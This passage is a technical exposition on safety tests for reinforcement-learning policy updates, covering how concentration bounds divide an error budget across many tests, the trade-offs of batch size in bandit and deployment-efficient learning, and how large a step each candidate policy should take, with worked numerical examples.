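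Huang and colleagues repeated the search in one experiment, on a classic inventory problem with stable demand. They ran ten rounds and added the best rule from each round to the starting set for the next. Compared with a strong standard rule, one of the two resulting rules cut costs by more than 2% in 41 of 96 scenarios and raised them by more than 2% in 8. They repeated the search because the standard rule was hard to beat in one round and a single longer search would have required too much computation. They deployed no rule between rounds, so the later rounds produced new proposals without new deployment data.

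## How much does each additional safety test cost?

Dividing the data among more tests weakens each test a lot, but dividing the lifetime budget among them has little effect. A smaller batch size often does both at once, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

Hoeffding's formula separates them. Suppose the company caps its weighted returns so that they lie between 0 and 1. With k tests and equal shares, δ = Δ/k, and the penalty is

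√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = √(ln(k/Δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of trajectories in the test. If there are M test trajectories in total and each test uses new ones, then n = M/k and the penalty becomes

√k × √(ln(k/Δ) / 2M)

Dividing the budget puts k inside the logarithm, where it has little effect. Dividing the data puts √k in front.

With N = 10,000 trajectories and four fifths of them for testing, M is 8,000. For Δ = 0.05 the penalties are as follows:

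| Tests (k) | Per-test error (δ) | New trajectories per test | Penalty with new data | Penalty if each test could use all 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 800 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 80 | 0.218 | 0.022 |

Running a hundred tests, each on new data, makes the penalty 16 times as large as running one. Splitting the data multiplies the penalty by √100 = 10, while splitting the budget multiplies it by only √(ln 2000 / ln 20) ≈ 1.6.

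Suppose the floor is 0.60 and a candidate's weighted returns average 0.65. If this is the only test, the lower bound is 0.636 and the candidate passes. If it is one of ten tests, each on new data, the bound is 0.592 and the candidate fails. If the test could use all 8,000 trajectories, the candidate would pass even as one of a hundred tests, with a bound of 0.628.

The operator can instead keep the penalty fixed and let the sample for each test grow. Ten tests then need about 1.8 times as much data per test as one test, a hundred need 2.5 times as much, and a thousand need 3.3 times as much. Adding a second test raises the data needed per test by 23%, adding an eleventh raises it by 1.8%, and adding a 101st raises it by 0.13%. But if every test needs its own trajectories, a hundred tests need about 254 times as many trajectories in total as one test.

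Checking several requirements at each test also increases the number of checks. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring the risks of AI systems, divides its allowed failure probability δ equally among three components of risk at each of T future steps, so each check gets δ/(3T). Under Hoeffding's formula, going from 100 checks to 300 requires only 14% more data per check. *CENTRY* describes equal division as easy to implement but not necessarily efficient. An operator who does not know the number of tests in advance has to use unequal shares.

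### Thirty-two tests on one test set

Software engineers often test every change to a program automatically before accepting it. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues built such a system for machine-learning models and calculated how many labelled examples it needs (*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, 2019). Measuring one model's accuracy to within 0.01, with an error probability of 0.0001, takes about 46,000 examples under Hoeffding's formula. Testing 32 models on the same examples takes about 63,000, as long as the developers do not see the results. Using new examples for every model takes 32 × 63,000, or about two million.

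At two seconds per label, an engineer can label 14,400 examples in an eight-hour day. One engineer would therefore need between four and five days to label a single set shared by 32 tests, and about 141 days to label a separate set for each test.

Developers who see the results can adapt their next model to the test set. Renggli and colleagues deal with this as Daedalus does, by replacing the set only when a model passes. By the argument given earlier for Daedalus, 63,000 examples per set are then still enough.

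Under this rule, how much dividing the data raises the penalty depends on the number of candidates that pass, not the number of tests. Suppose Daedalus runs a hundred rounds with 80 new test trajectories in each. If only the last candidate passes, its test uses all 8,000 trajectories, with a penalty of 0.022. If candidates pass in rounds 25, 50, 75 and 100, each of those tests uses 2,000 trajectories, with a penalty of 0.044. If a candidate passes in every round, each test uses only 80 trajectories, with a penalty of 0.218.

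Renggli and colleagues also considered keeping the set after successes, as Daedalus2 does. They allow for all 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures by dividing δ by 2³². Because δ is inside a logarithm, this adds only 32 × ln 2 to the logarithm, and the requirement rises to about 157,000 examples. The same precaution could give Daedalus2 a lifetime guarantee if it ranked its approved policies on training data alone. In the example with 8,000 test trajectories and a hundred tests, the final penalty would be 0.067. This is three times the penalty for a simple division of the budget, but less than a third of the penalty with new data for each test.

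### The price depends on the bound

The version of Daedalus with a strict guarantee doesn't use Hoeffding's inequality. It uses a modified form of the empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil (2009) derived in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. Its penalty is

√(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the capped returns and c is the cap. The logarithm contains 2/δ instead of 1/δ because the method must allow for errors in two estimates, the variance and the mean, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains.

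The variance term is small when returns vary little, which is why this bound can be tighter than Hoeffding's. The range term doesn't depend on the variance and shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so dividing the data among k tests multiplies it by about k.

Suppose the capped returns have a standard deviation of 0.1 and c = 1. With one test on 8,000 trajectories, the empirical Bernstein penalty is 0.004, compared with 0.014 for Hoeffding. With ten tests on 800 trajectories each, the penalty per test is 0.030, compared with 0.058. With a hundred tests on 80 each, it is 0.291, which is larger than Hoeffding's 0.218. The range term alone is 0.245, so the empirical Bernstein bound would be worse than Hoeffding's even if every return were identical. If all hundred tests could use the full 8,000 trajectories, the penalty would be only 0.007. Thomas saw a similar reversal on a gridworld,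 where Hoeffding's bound was sometimes better with few trajectories but the empirical Bernstein bound was better with more. Without capping, neither bound rose above zero on that gridworld.

Small batches also make it harder to choose the cap. A high cap enlarges the range term, especially when n is small, while a low cap removes real reward from the average. The algorithm must choose the cap using data it does not use for the bound, and Thomas sets aside a fifth of each test set for this. A test with 80 trajectories therefore uses 16 to choose the cap and only 64 to compute the bound.

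*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) improves on a bound that Anderson published in 1969, which it describes as arguably the best existing bound with a strict guarantee for small samples. Anderson's bound is at least as tight as Hoeffding's for any sample at the usual confidence levels. In the form that Thomas uses, it in effect replaces the highest returns with zeros before averaging. The share it replaces is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), which in our example is 1.5% for one test, 6.1% for each of ten tests and 23% for each of a hundred.

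That is a serious problem when rewards are rare. On the advertising website, users click on 0.43% of visits and visit at most ten times each, so at most about 4.3% of them ever click. With ten tests of 800 users each, Anderson's bound would usually discard every click and return a lower bound of zero, no matter how good the candidate was.

#### Bounds that use only the variance

Some importance weights have no maximum, for example when a policy chooses a continuous action, such as a steering angle, from a normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality then does not apply without a cap. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, therefore used Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, which needs only a finite variance. For returns between 0 and 1, their penalty is

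√((1 − δ)d / (δn))

where d is the average squared importance weight. It equals 1 if the candidate is identical to the running policy and grows as the two diverge.

Here δ is in the denominator rather than inside a logarithm, so the data needed per test grow almost in proportion to k. Even with d = 1, the penalty in our example is 0.049 for one test, 0.50 for each of ten and 5.0 for each of a hundred, on a scale that ends at 1. Metelli and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the bound to guide the search for a policy, not to keep a lifetime budget.

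The next table shows how much more data each test needs to keep the same penalty when Δ = 0.05, compared with a single test:

| Bound | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| t-test, if the average is normally distributed | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Cantelli | 10.5 | 105 | 1,053 |

Later work shows that tests need not require this much data, even when the weights have no maximum. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) replaces the plain average with one that dampens large weighted values. If S is the mean of the squared weighted values, the error is at most 2√(S ln(2/δ) / n), so δ again appears only inside a logarithm. Reaching exactly this rate requires knowing S to set the amount of smoothing. But the one-sided bound that a safety test needs holds for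 any amount fixed in advance, though a poor choice makes it looser. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) gets a similar dependence on δ even when rewards are unbounded. Both methods treat single decisions, so a company would have to adapt them to whole trajectories, whose weights vary much more.

The choice of bound can matter more than the number of tests. Renggli and colleagues applied their system to eight successive versions of a program that recognises emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 examples for the seven comparisons. Successive versions disagreed on at most a tenth of cases, so a bound that accounts for the resulting small variance needed no more than the 5,509 examples available.

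### The t-test and the bootstrap at small δ

A small δ moves the cut-off far into the tail of the distribution, where the approximations behind the t-test and the bootstrap are least reliable.

Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap calibration be applied?*, studied this problem for genetic data, where researchers may run thousands of tests on a few dozen observations each. If the data have skewness κ, the true probability that the t statistic exceeds a cut-off x is roughly the probability under a normal distribution multiplied by

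exp(−κx³ / (3√n))

For a single test at δ = 0.05 on 8,000 trajectories, x is 1.64, and a skewness of 2 changes the error probability by about 3%. For one of a hundred tests, each on 80 trajectories, x is 3.29, and the same skewness changes the probability by a factor of about 14. The formula is only a rough guide with so few trajectories, but the cube of x shows that the approximation gets worse as the operator demands more certainty.

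This is dangerous when the skewness κ is negative. With κ = −2, the error would be about 14 times what δ allows, and a nominal lifetime budget of 0.05 would really be about 0.7. But importance weights usually produce a few very large values, which make κ positive. The t-test then makes fewer errors than δ allows, and the company rejects good candidates unnecessarily. Phan and colleagues warn that weighted averages remain skewed well beyond the 30 observations commonly considered sufficient.

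Returns are negatively skewed when a policy nearly always succeeds but sometimes fails badly. Suppose the floor is 0.995 and a candidate's return is 1 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its performance is 0.99 and it is unsafe. Suppose also that it is similar enough to the running policy that all the weights are close to 1. A batch of 80 trajectories has a 45% chance of containing no failures. The returns in such a batch are all 1, so the t-test and the bootstrap both put the lower bound at 1, and the candidate passes. Reducing δ does not help, because the t-test's margin is a multiple of the standard error, which is zero. With 8,000 trajectories, a batch without failures would practically never occur.

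Fan and colleagues proved that the t-test keeps its overall error rate as long as the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than the cube root of the sample size. For the bootstrap with bounded data, the limit is the square root. These results describe what happens as samples grow, so they do not give a cut-off for a particular sample size. In their simulations, the bootstrap was more accurate with 20 or 50 observations. With six, the t-test was more accurate, though both were poor.

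The bootstrap also needs more computation when δ is small. With the 2,000 resamples that Thomas and his co-authors use, the bound at δ = 0.05 lies near the hundredth-lowest resampled average. At δ = 0.0005 it lies near the lowest, which varies a lot from one run to the next. Fan and colleagues raised the number of resamples from 2,000 to 9,000 as they lowered the error level from 0.02 to 0.005, which kept at least 40 resamples beyond the cut-off. Keeping 40 beyond the cut-off at δ = 0.0005 would take 80,000 resamples for every policy the search considers.

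### Failed tests use the budget too

A test uses up its share of the budget even if the policy fails, because the company risked passing an unsafe policy when it ran the test.

If the company could reclaim the share after every failure, the guarantee would no longer hold. It could test the same unsafe candidate at δ = 0.05 repeatedly, with new data each time. If the candidate had exactly a 5% chance of passing each test, it would have a 99.4% chance of passing at least once in a hundred tests, but the company would have counted only one test. Dejavu avoids this because it carries a share forward only after a promotion.

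With Hoeffding's inequality, hopeless tests add fairly little to the penalty as long as the company keeps the data. Adding ninety of them to ten useful tests raises the penalty on 8,000 trajectories from 0.018 to 0.022, and the company needs 43% more data to bring it back to 0.018. If the company empties the test set after each failure, the ninety extra tests raise the penalty from 0.058 to 0.218. With Cantelli's inequality, the company would need about ten times as much data to offset the extra tests, even if it kept everything.

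Some failed tests are avoidable. If Daedalus finds no policy with a predicted bound above the floor, it still tests the one that comes closest. Under a lifetime budget, the company should skip that test and save the share of the budget it would have used. Skipping doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the prediction uses only training data. Some tests would still fail, since the predictions are often too optimistic. A company could also wait until the test set has doubled before trying again, which would cut a hundred tests to about seven.

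### Why the true risk may be lower

The true lifetime risk may be far below Δ, but with independent tests the union bound accounts for almost none of the difference. If a hundred independent tests each had an error probability of exactly 0.0005, the chance of at least one error would be 4.9%, compared with the 5% given by the union bound. Using the exact formula for independent tests would save about 0.3% of the data.

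The union bound is much looser when tests share data. After 99 failures in a row, the hundredth test in Daedalus uses 8,000 trajectories, 7,920 of which were also in the previous test. If the two candidates are similar, the two tests will nearly always give the same result. The hundredth test then adds very little risk, but the union bound still adds that test's full error probability.

Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative for each separate test. Returns vary most when half are zeros and half are ones. Even then, the average of 8,000 returns exceeds the true mean by at least the full penalty of 0.014 only about 0.7% of the time, compared with the 5% limit set by δ.

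The quality of the candidates may matter most. The limit δ has to hold even for a candidate just below the floor, but one well below it almost never passes. In a test on 800 trajectories with δ = 0.005, a candidate 0.05 below the floor passes only if its measured average is at least 0.108 above its true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of such an error is at most about one in a hundred million. Most of the real risk therefore comes from policies slightly below the floor, which also do the least harm.

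In practice, a safety test can approve harmful changes much less often than its guarantee allows. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) reports an experiment on insulin doses for a simulated diabetic patient. The algorithm was allowed to return a change that made dangerously low blood sugar more common with probability at most 0.05, but it never did. A version without one of its variance-reduction techniques sometimes did, but much less than 5% of the time. Each trial made only one decision, so the experiment doesn't show how large the margin would be over a lifetime of tests.

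An operator can't safely rely on this margin to run extra tests. Its size depends on how far the candidates are from the floor and how similar the tests are, and the operator has to set δ before knowing either.

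## What is lost by waiting for a larger batch?

Extra tests do fairly little harm if a company keeps its test data after a failure, but they are worth running only if waiting does a lot of harm. While the company waits, users get a worse policy than they could have had. Waiting also hurts the company's search for its next improvement, because the old policy keeps collecting the data used in that search.

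### Improvements wait for the next test

Suppose the advertising website runs a test after every β users, and a policy good enough to pass becomes available at a random moment between two tests. On average it waits for β/2 users. With β = 25,000, that is 12,500 users. If each of them visits ten times and the new policy would raise the click rate from 0.0043 to 0.0050, the site loses

12,500 × 10 × 0.0007 ≈ 88 clicks

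on top of the 538 that those users do make. With β = 1,000, the loss is between three and four clicks.

Dividing the same gain among several improvements does not change the number of clicks lost. Seven improvements of 0.0001 each wait for 12,500 users on average, and the site again loses 88 clicks. The loss from waiting is therefore about β/2 times the total gain, however long the system runs, so a site that expects ten million users can reasonably use larger batches than one that expects 50,000.

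This calculation assumes that the policy passes its first test. If it passes each test with probability p, independently of the others, the average wait is β/2 + β(1 − p)/p. Testing every 25,000 users with a 90% chance of passing gives an average wait of about 15,300 users. Testing every 5,000 users with a 20% chance gives 22,500. So a smaller batch can lengthen the wait if it makes the tests too weak. A changing environment is another reason not to wait. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) analyses the worst case with equal batches, where the unavoidable loss doubles when the batch size quadruples.

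### Old policies give poor data about better ones

Thomas attributes Daedalus2's advantage over a single large batch to the more informative data that improved policies produce.

Importance weights show how large this effect can be. As a rule of thumb, n trajectories from the running policy are worth n divided by the average squared weight, counted in trajectories from the candidate itself. Suppose the running policy shows advertisement group A half the time, the best policy shows it with probability 0.8, and every user visits ten times. For one visit, the average squared weight is

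0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36

and for ten visits it is 1.36¹⁰, or about 21.6. A batch of 25,000 trajectories is then worth only about 1,200 from the best policy.

A late first update also delays the second. Suppose the site switches after this batch to an intermediate policy that shows group A with probability 0.65. The average squared weight falls to about 2.6, so the next 25,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 9,700. If the site had kept its original policy for both batches, the effective sample size of all 50,000 trajectories would be only about 2,300.

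Sometimes the old policy never reaches the situations that matter, so no weighting of its data can help. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball. A poor player never gets to a nearly empty wall, so records of its games contain nothing about how to finish. Similarly, patients who give up after an ineffective first stage of treatment leave no data about the later stages.

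Recent experiments have varied the batch size directly, though without safety tests. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) divides 50,000 trajectories into batches of 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000, for between 10 and 5,000 updates. Smaller batches generally gave faster improvement per trajectory, and a method that updated after every trajectory and reused all its old data did better still. The experiment kept the same learning settings for every batch size, so poor tuning may explain some of the large batches' disadvantage.

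*Two Clocks* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. With one update per batch, large batches needed 20–45% more samples than small ones to reach the same accuracy. But at a more aggressive setting, one of two small-batch runs collapsed late in training and ended at about 5% accuracy, while the other reached 23%.

The advantage of small batches should also shrink over time. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) argues that small batches suit the early phase, when the policy and its data change quickly. Once the policy has nearly settled, new data resemble the old, and larger batches help by reducing noise.

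### How few updates are enough?

Statisticians have studied this question with *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and gets one reward each time. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. A learner that updates after every reward can keep its worst-case regret over N choices to the order of √N, and no learner can achieve a lower order.

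In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) ask how close a clinical trial can come to this with only a few batches. They consider two treatments and N patients. In each batch, half the patients get each treatment. If a statistical test then shows that one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. If no test has shown this before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the higher average so far.

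The method works because the batches grow. Suppose the results from the first t patients have not settled the question. The difference between the treatments is then probably no more than about 1/√t, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the next batch ends at patient t′, the loss up to that point is at most about t′/√t. To keep this at √N, the researchers can choose

t′ = √N × √t

With a million patients and a first batch of 1,000, further tests come after about 31,600, 178,000 and 422,000 patients. The ratio of N to t falls from 1,000 to 32, 5.6 and 2.4, each the square root of the one before. Bringing the ratio down to 2 takes log₂ log₂ N tests, which is about 4 for a million patients and about 5 for a trillion.

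The theorem gives these orders of worst-case regret, without constants and logarithmic factors:

| Batches | Worst-case regret | For N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | N^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | N^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | N^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | N^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| One per patient | N^(1/2) | 1,000 |

Equal batches do much worse. With five batches, the first contains 200,000 patients. If one treatment works for 60% of patients and the other for 50%, giving the worse one to half of that batch loses 10,000 successes, even though a few thousand patients would have been enough to detect the difference. Daedalus with a fixed β has the same drawback.

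Perchet and colleagues compared their schedule with UCB2, an algorithm that updates more often, in simulations with success rates or average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, their schedule had lower regret with five batches than UCB2 had with about 50. Across all the simulations, UCB2 usually had lower regret, but it would be impractical in many trials. For a study that measures results after six months, they calculate that their schedule would take a year and a half, while UCB2 could need 56 batches and take 28 years.

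*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options and proved that on the order of log log N batches are necessary as well as sufficient. Choosing the length of each batch based on earlier results hardly helps. However, these theorems concern the worst case, in which the options are hard to tell apart. When the best option is clearly better, a learner that updates constantly has a regret of only about log N, and matching that takes nearly log N batches, or about 20 for a million choices.

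Later work finds the same threshold in more complex settings. In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025), the best option depends on the features of each case, and the learner does not know in advance how hard the problem is. With too few batches, not knowing the difficulty raises regret by more than any power of log N, but on the order of log log N batches removes nearly all of this penalty. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) proves a comparable requirement for problems where similar options have similar rewards, and again finds that flexible batch lengths bring almost no gain.

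A learner with few batches also needs enough memory to store its results. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) proves that a learner with only about log N bits of memory needs a number of batches that grows roughly in proportion to the number of options. Daedalus avoids this problem by keeping all its training data.

### Longer episodes need more updates

Reinforcement learning is harder because each action affects which situations come next. The basic theoretical setting has S situations, A possible actions and episodes of H actions each, and the learner does not know how actions lead from one situation to another.

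In this setting, *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) proved that a learner can change its policy rarely without worsening its regret bound. Part of the motivation was medicine, where experts may have to approve every new policy. The algorithm revises its estimates after every episode but acts on an older copy. For each action in each situation, it refreshes the copy at every early visit, and later only each time the number of visits has grown by a fixed percentage. The number of policy changes therefore grows like log N instead of N.

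The constants are large, though. With ten actions per episode, the algorithm refreshes the copy at each of the first 1,000 visits and then whenever the count has grown by about 0.45%. By 100,000 visits, it has refreshed that one entry about 2,000 times. That is far fewer than one refresh per visit, but still far too many if an expert must approve each one.

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, reduced the growth to log log N in the same setting, for known rewards. Their algorithm starts with a list of all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation. It works in stages that lengthen as in the clinical trial. In each stage, it runs policies chosen to reach every situation and try every action, uses the data to estimate how well each listed policy performs, and removes those clearly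 worse than the best.

An improved version needs on the order of H + log log N batches, but each batch can contain many policies. On a four-by-four gridworld with four actions and ten moves, H × S × A is 10 × 16 × 4 = 640. The original algorithm explores twice per stage, so it may run 1,280 policies in each stage and about 5,000 over four stages. Qiao and colleagues prove that any learner whose regret grows like √N must change its policy on the order of H × S × A × log log N times in the worst case.

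The algorithm is also impractical because it has to examine the whole list of policies, which starts with 4¹⁶⁰ entries on this gridworld. Its regret nearly matches that of constant updating only in how it grows with N. For this gridworld, the proven bound on its regret is about 40 times the theoretical minimum, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Huang and colleagues consider problems that may have too many situations to list, but whose rewards and transitions depend linearly on a fixed set of known features. They ask how many deployments a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy when every deployment collects the same number of trajectories. The number of deployments must grow in proportion to the number of features times H if the learner can deploy only deterministic policies, and almost in proportion to H even if it can mix policies at random.

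In the worst case, each deployment extends the useful data only a little further into the episode, since the learner can't explore the later part until it knows how to get there. A larger batch barely helps unless it is enormous, because a policy that chooses at random between two actions 50 times follows any particular sequence only about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

More deployments can also reduce the batch size that the proof requires. In one of their algorithms for deterministic policies, halving the permitted error requires 16 times as many trajectories per deployment. Tripling the number of deployments reduces that factor to about 5.

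For low regret in this linear setting, *A Tutorial* (2025) still lists a gap between the best lower bound on policy changes, which grows like log log N, and the best algorithm, which needs log N. It adds that most practical algorithms still change their policy almost constantly.

### Learning with five to ten deployments

*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *deployment efficiency* for learning with few data-collecting policies. Some older algorithms already collected a large batch of data between updates, but researchers had done little work on them with neural networks. The paper's method, BREMEN, trains several models on each batch to predict the result of an action. It then improves the policy in simulated episodes, starting from a copy of the policy that collected the data and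 limiting the size of each change.

On four simulated robots, BREMEN learned successful policies from a random start in 5 deployments of 200,000 actions each or 10 of 100,000. Existing methods often made little progress under the same limits. Without these limits, the standard algorithm SAC needed less data than BREMEN, but it changed its policy after every action, so it used 100,000 to 500,000 deployments.

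The choice of learning method still matters with large batches. Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) note in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* that robots trained to imitate their own recorded behaviour often stop improving at a mediocre level. The team got better results when the robot picked the best of several actions proposed by its policy, and when the policy could represent a wide range of behaviour.

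### Would these learners pass a safety test?

The lower bounds apply to every learner in their settings, so adding a safety test cannot reduce the number of updates needed. The algorithms are harder to transfer because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, research on learning with few policy changes generally limits regret or the amount of data, not the chance that a new policy is worse than the old one.

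A very bad policy adds little regret if it runs only briefly. The first stage of Qiao and colleagues' algorithm covers 2,000 of a million episodes, so even if every policy in that stage earned nothing, the loss would be at most 0.2% of the available reward. But a lifetime guarantee would be broken as soon as one of those policies fell below the floor.

The untested choice before the last batch of the clinical trial can be unsafe even when it adds little regret. Suppose the treatments work for 50.0% and 50.1% of patients, and the last batch starts after 640,000 of a million patients. The worse treatment then has the higher observed success rate about 21% of the time. Choosing it for the remaining 360,000 patients loses only about 360 successes. But if the safety floor is the better treatment's success rate, the trial has about a 21% chance of an unsafe deployment.

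An exploratory policy may also fail the test. On the advertising website, choosing between the two groups by coin toss gives useful data about both, but its click rate of 0.0027 is far below the floor of 0.0043. Huang and colleagues suggest following an exploratory policy in only a small share α of trajectories and a cautious one in the rest, which makes the exploratory data take 1/α times as long to collect. Their safety condition also lets performance fall slightly at every update, so it permits the gradual decline described earlier. They leave open how safety should be defined.

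With a fixed floor, the site can explore more once it has improved. At a click rate of 0.0050, it could use the coin toss for up to 30% of users and keep its average above the floor of 0.0043. Before its first improvement, it could not use the coin toss at all, because any use would bring the average below the floor. An early first update therefore allows exploration as well as giving better data. If the company set the floor at 0.0042, it could use the coin toss for about 6% of users from the start.

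## How large a change should each candidate policy make?

An early update gives the website better data and more room to explore, but only if the candidate policy passes its test. Whether it passes depends heavily on the size of the change. A very small change usually offers a gain too small to detect, and a very large one makes the importance weights vary so much that the lower bound is useless.

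### How a large step spreads the weights

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, 20 times per episode, and the old policy picks each with probability 0.5. A candidate picks A with probability 0.5 + s, where s is the step. For one decision, the weight is 1 + 2s if the old policy picked A and 1 − 2s if it picked B, so the average squared weight is

½(1 + 2s)² + ½(1 − 2s)² = 1 + 4s²

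The policy makes each choice independently, so the average squared weight over the whole episode is (1 + 4s²)²⁰. This is about 2.2 when the probability of A moves to 0.6, 19 when it moves to 0.7, and 470 when it moves to 0.8. By the rule of thumb used earlier, 10,000 trajectories from the old policy are worth about 4,600, 510 and 21 trajectories from the candidate, respectively.

The last number is so low because the old policy rarely behaves like the candidate. A candidate that picks A with probability 0.8 picks it at least 16 times in 63% of its episodes, but the old policy does so in only 0.6%. On average, that 0.6% of episodes accounts for 63% of the total weight. An episode with 20 A's has a weight of about 12,000.

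The effect of a change also depends on the old policy's probabilities. If the old policy picks A with probability p and the new one raises that probability by s, the average squared weight for one decision is 1 + s²/(p(1 − p)). Over 20 decisions, raising the probability of A by 0.1 each time gives an average squared weight of 2.2 if p is 0.5, but more than a million if p is 0.01. A limit on the change in probability therefore does not control the weights when some actions are rare. Thomas names very different policies and very long trajectories as cases that his methods cannot yet handle.

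The company can reduce the spread by weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions cannot have affected that reward. Theocharous and colleagues do this in most of their applications. If every decision earned the same reward, this method would reduce the equivalent of the average squared weight for the move to 0.8 from 470 to about 29.

### Why very small steps waste data

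With a step of 0.01, the weights add almost no noise, but the returns still vary. Suppose the old policy's returns average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and performance rises by 0.005 for every 0.01 of step. If the floor is 0.40, a t-test at δ = 0.05 needs almost 10,000 trajectories before its penalty falls to 0.005, the size of the gain.

A paired test needs far fewer. It multiplies each return by the weight minus 1, and the average of these products estimates the candidate's performance minus the old policy's. Because each trajectory contributes to both estimates, most of the noise cancels. If the size of a return is unrelated to its weight, the variance is roughly

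0.25 × ((1 + 4s²)²⁰ − 1)

where 0.25 is the average squared return. For a step of 0.01, the standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.045, and the test needs only about 220 trajectories.

But making the step even smaller barely reduces the number of trajectories the test needs. Halving the step halves both the gain and the noise, so the test still needs about 220 trajectories. A step of 0.05 needs only about 240 and gains five times as much.

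### The best step in this example

Suppose the company wants to raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8 in equal steps, with a paired test on new data for each. The data needed per test are proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gain, and the gain is proportional to s. The number of steps is 0.3/s. The total is therefore proportional to

((1 + 4s²)²⁰ − 1) / s³

| Step | Average squared weight | Trajectories per test | Tests | Total trajectories |
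|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 217 | 30 | 6,500 |
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 238 | 6 | 1,430 |
| 0.10 | 2.19 | 322 | 3 | 970 |
| 0.15 | 5.60 | 554 | 2 | 1,110 |
| 0.30 | 469 | 14,060 | 1 | 14,060 |

The total data needed is lowest at a step of about 0.11. Steps of 0.01 need about 7 times as much data, and a single step of 0.3 needs about 15 times as much. Any step between 0.07 and 0.15 needs at most 17% more than the best one, so the company doesn't have to find the minimum exactly. With the sample sizes in the table, each candidate has only an even chance of passing. A 90% chance would take about 3.2 times as much data at every step size, so the comparison between step sizes would not change.

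At the best step, the average squared weight is about 2.5. Longer episodes reach that value at a smaller step, so the best step is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions. With 80 decisions instead of 20, the best step would be about 0.05.

This is only an illustration, because it assumes that every step behaves like the first. That is nearly true of the weights in the middle of the range, where moving from 0.7 to 0.8 gives an average squared weight of 2.5 instead of 2.2, but moving from 0.9 to 1 gives 8.2. Gains also tend to shrink as a policy approaches the best one, so later tests need more data.

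The calculation also ignores the lifetime budget, and dividing that budget among the tests would favour slightly larger steps. It assumes averages are normally distributed, which is too optimistic for large steps, where a few trajectories dominate. If the company weighted each reward only by earlier decisions, and every decision earned the same reward, the best step would rise to about 0.15. A single step of 0.3 would then need between three and four times the minimum.

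### Tiny steps under a fixed floor

A fixed floor can make tiny steps look much better than they are. Suppose the floor is still 0.40, but the running policy has reached 0.50. With 100 test trajectories, the t-test passes any candidate that averages at least about 0.45. A candidate identical to the running policy would pass about 95% of the time, and a slightly worse one, at 0.49, about 91%. Passing is good evidence that a candidate is above 0.40, but no evidence that it is better than the running policy. A company that judged its step size by the share of tests passed would choose steps far too small.

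Daedalus also requires the candidate to have the highest estimated performance on its list, but it makes this comparison on the same training set it used to choose the candidate. The search tends to pick policies that happened to look good on those trajectories, and they look good again in the comparison. A tiny step in the wrong direction can therefore pass both checks.

Raising the floor fixes this. Thomas and colleagues kept the floor fixed in their experiments, but they note that the user could reset it in each round to the estimated performance of the best or latest policy. Thomas also mentions earlier experiments with a higher floor, which allowed a policy change only after a significant improvement. If the floor were 0.02 above current performance in the two-action example, a candidate would need a step of more than 0.04 to count as safe.

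### How Daedalus chooses its step

Daedalus searches over whole policies instead of moving by a gradient step of a chosen size, so the size of each change comes out of the search. As described earlier, it looks for the highest estimated performance among policies whose predicted lower bound reaches the floor. For the t-test, the prediction is

predicted bound = average − t × σ / √m

The average and the standard deviation σ come from the weighted returns in the training set, while m is the number of trajectories in the test set. The multiplier t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large test set. Daedalus also uses m instead of the training set's size in the concentration inequality, and it draws resamples of m trajectories when it uses the bootstrap.

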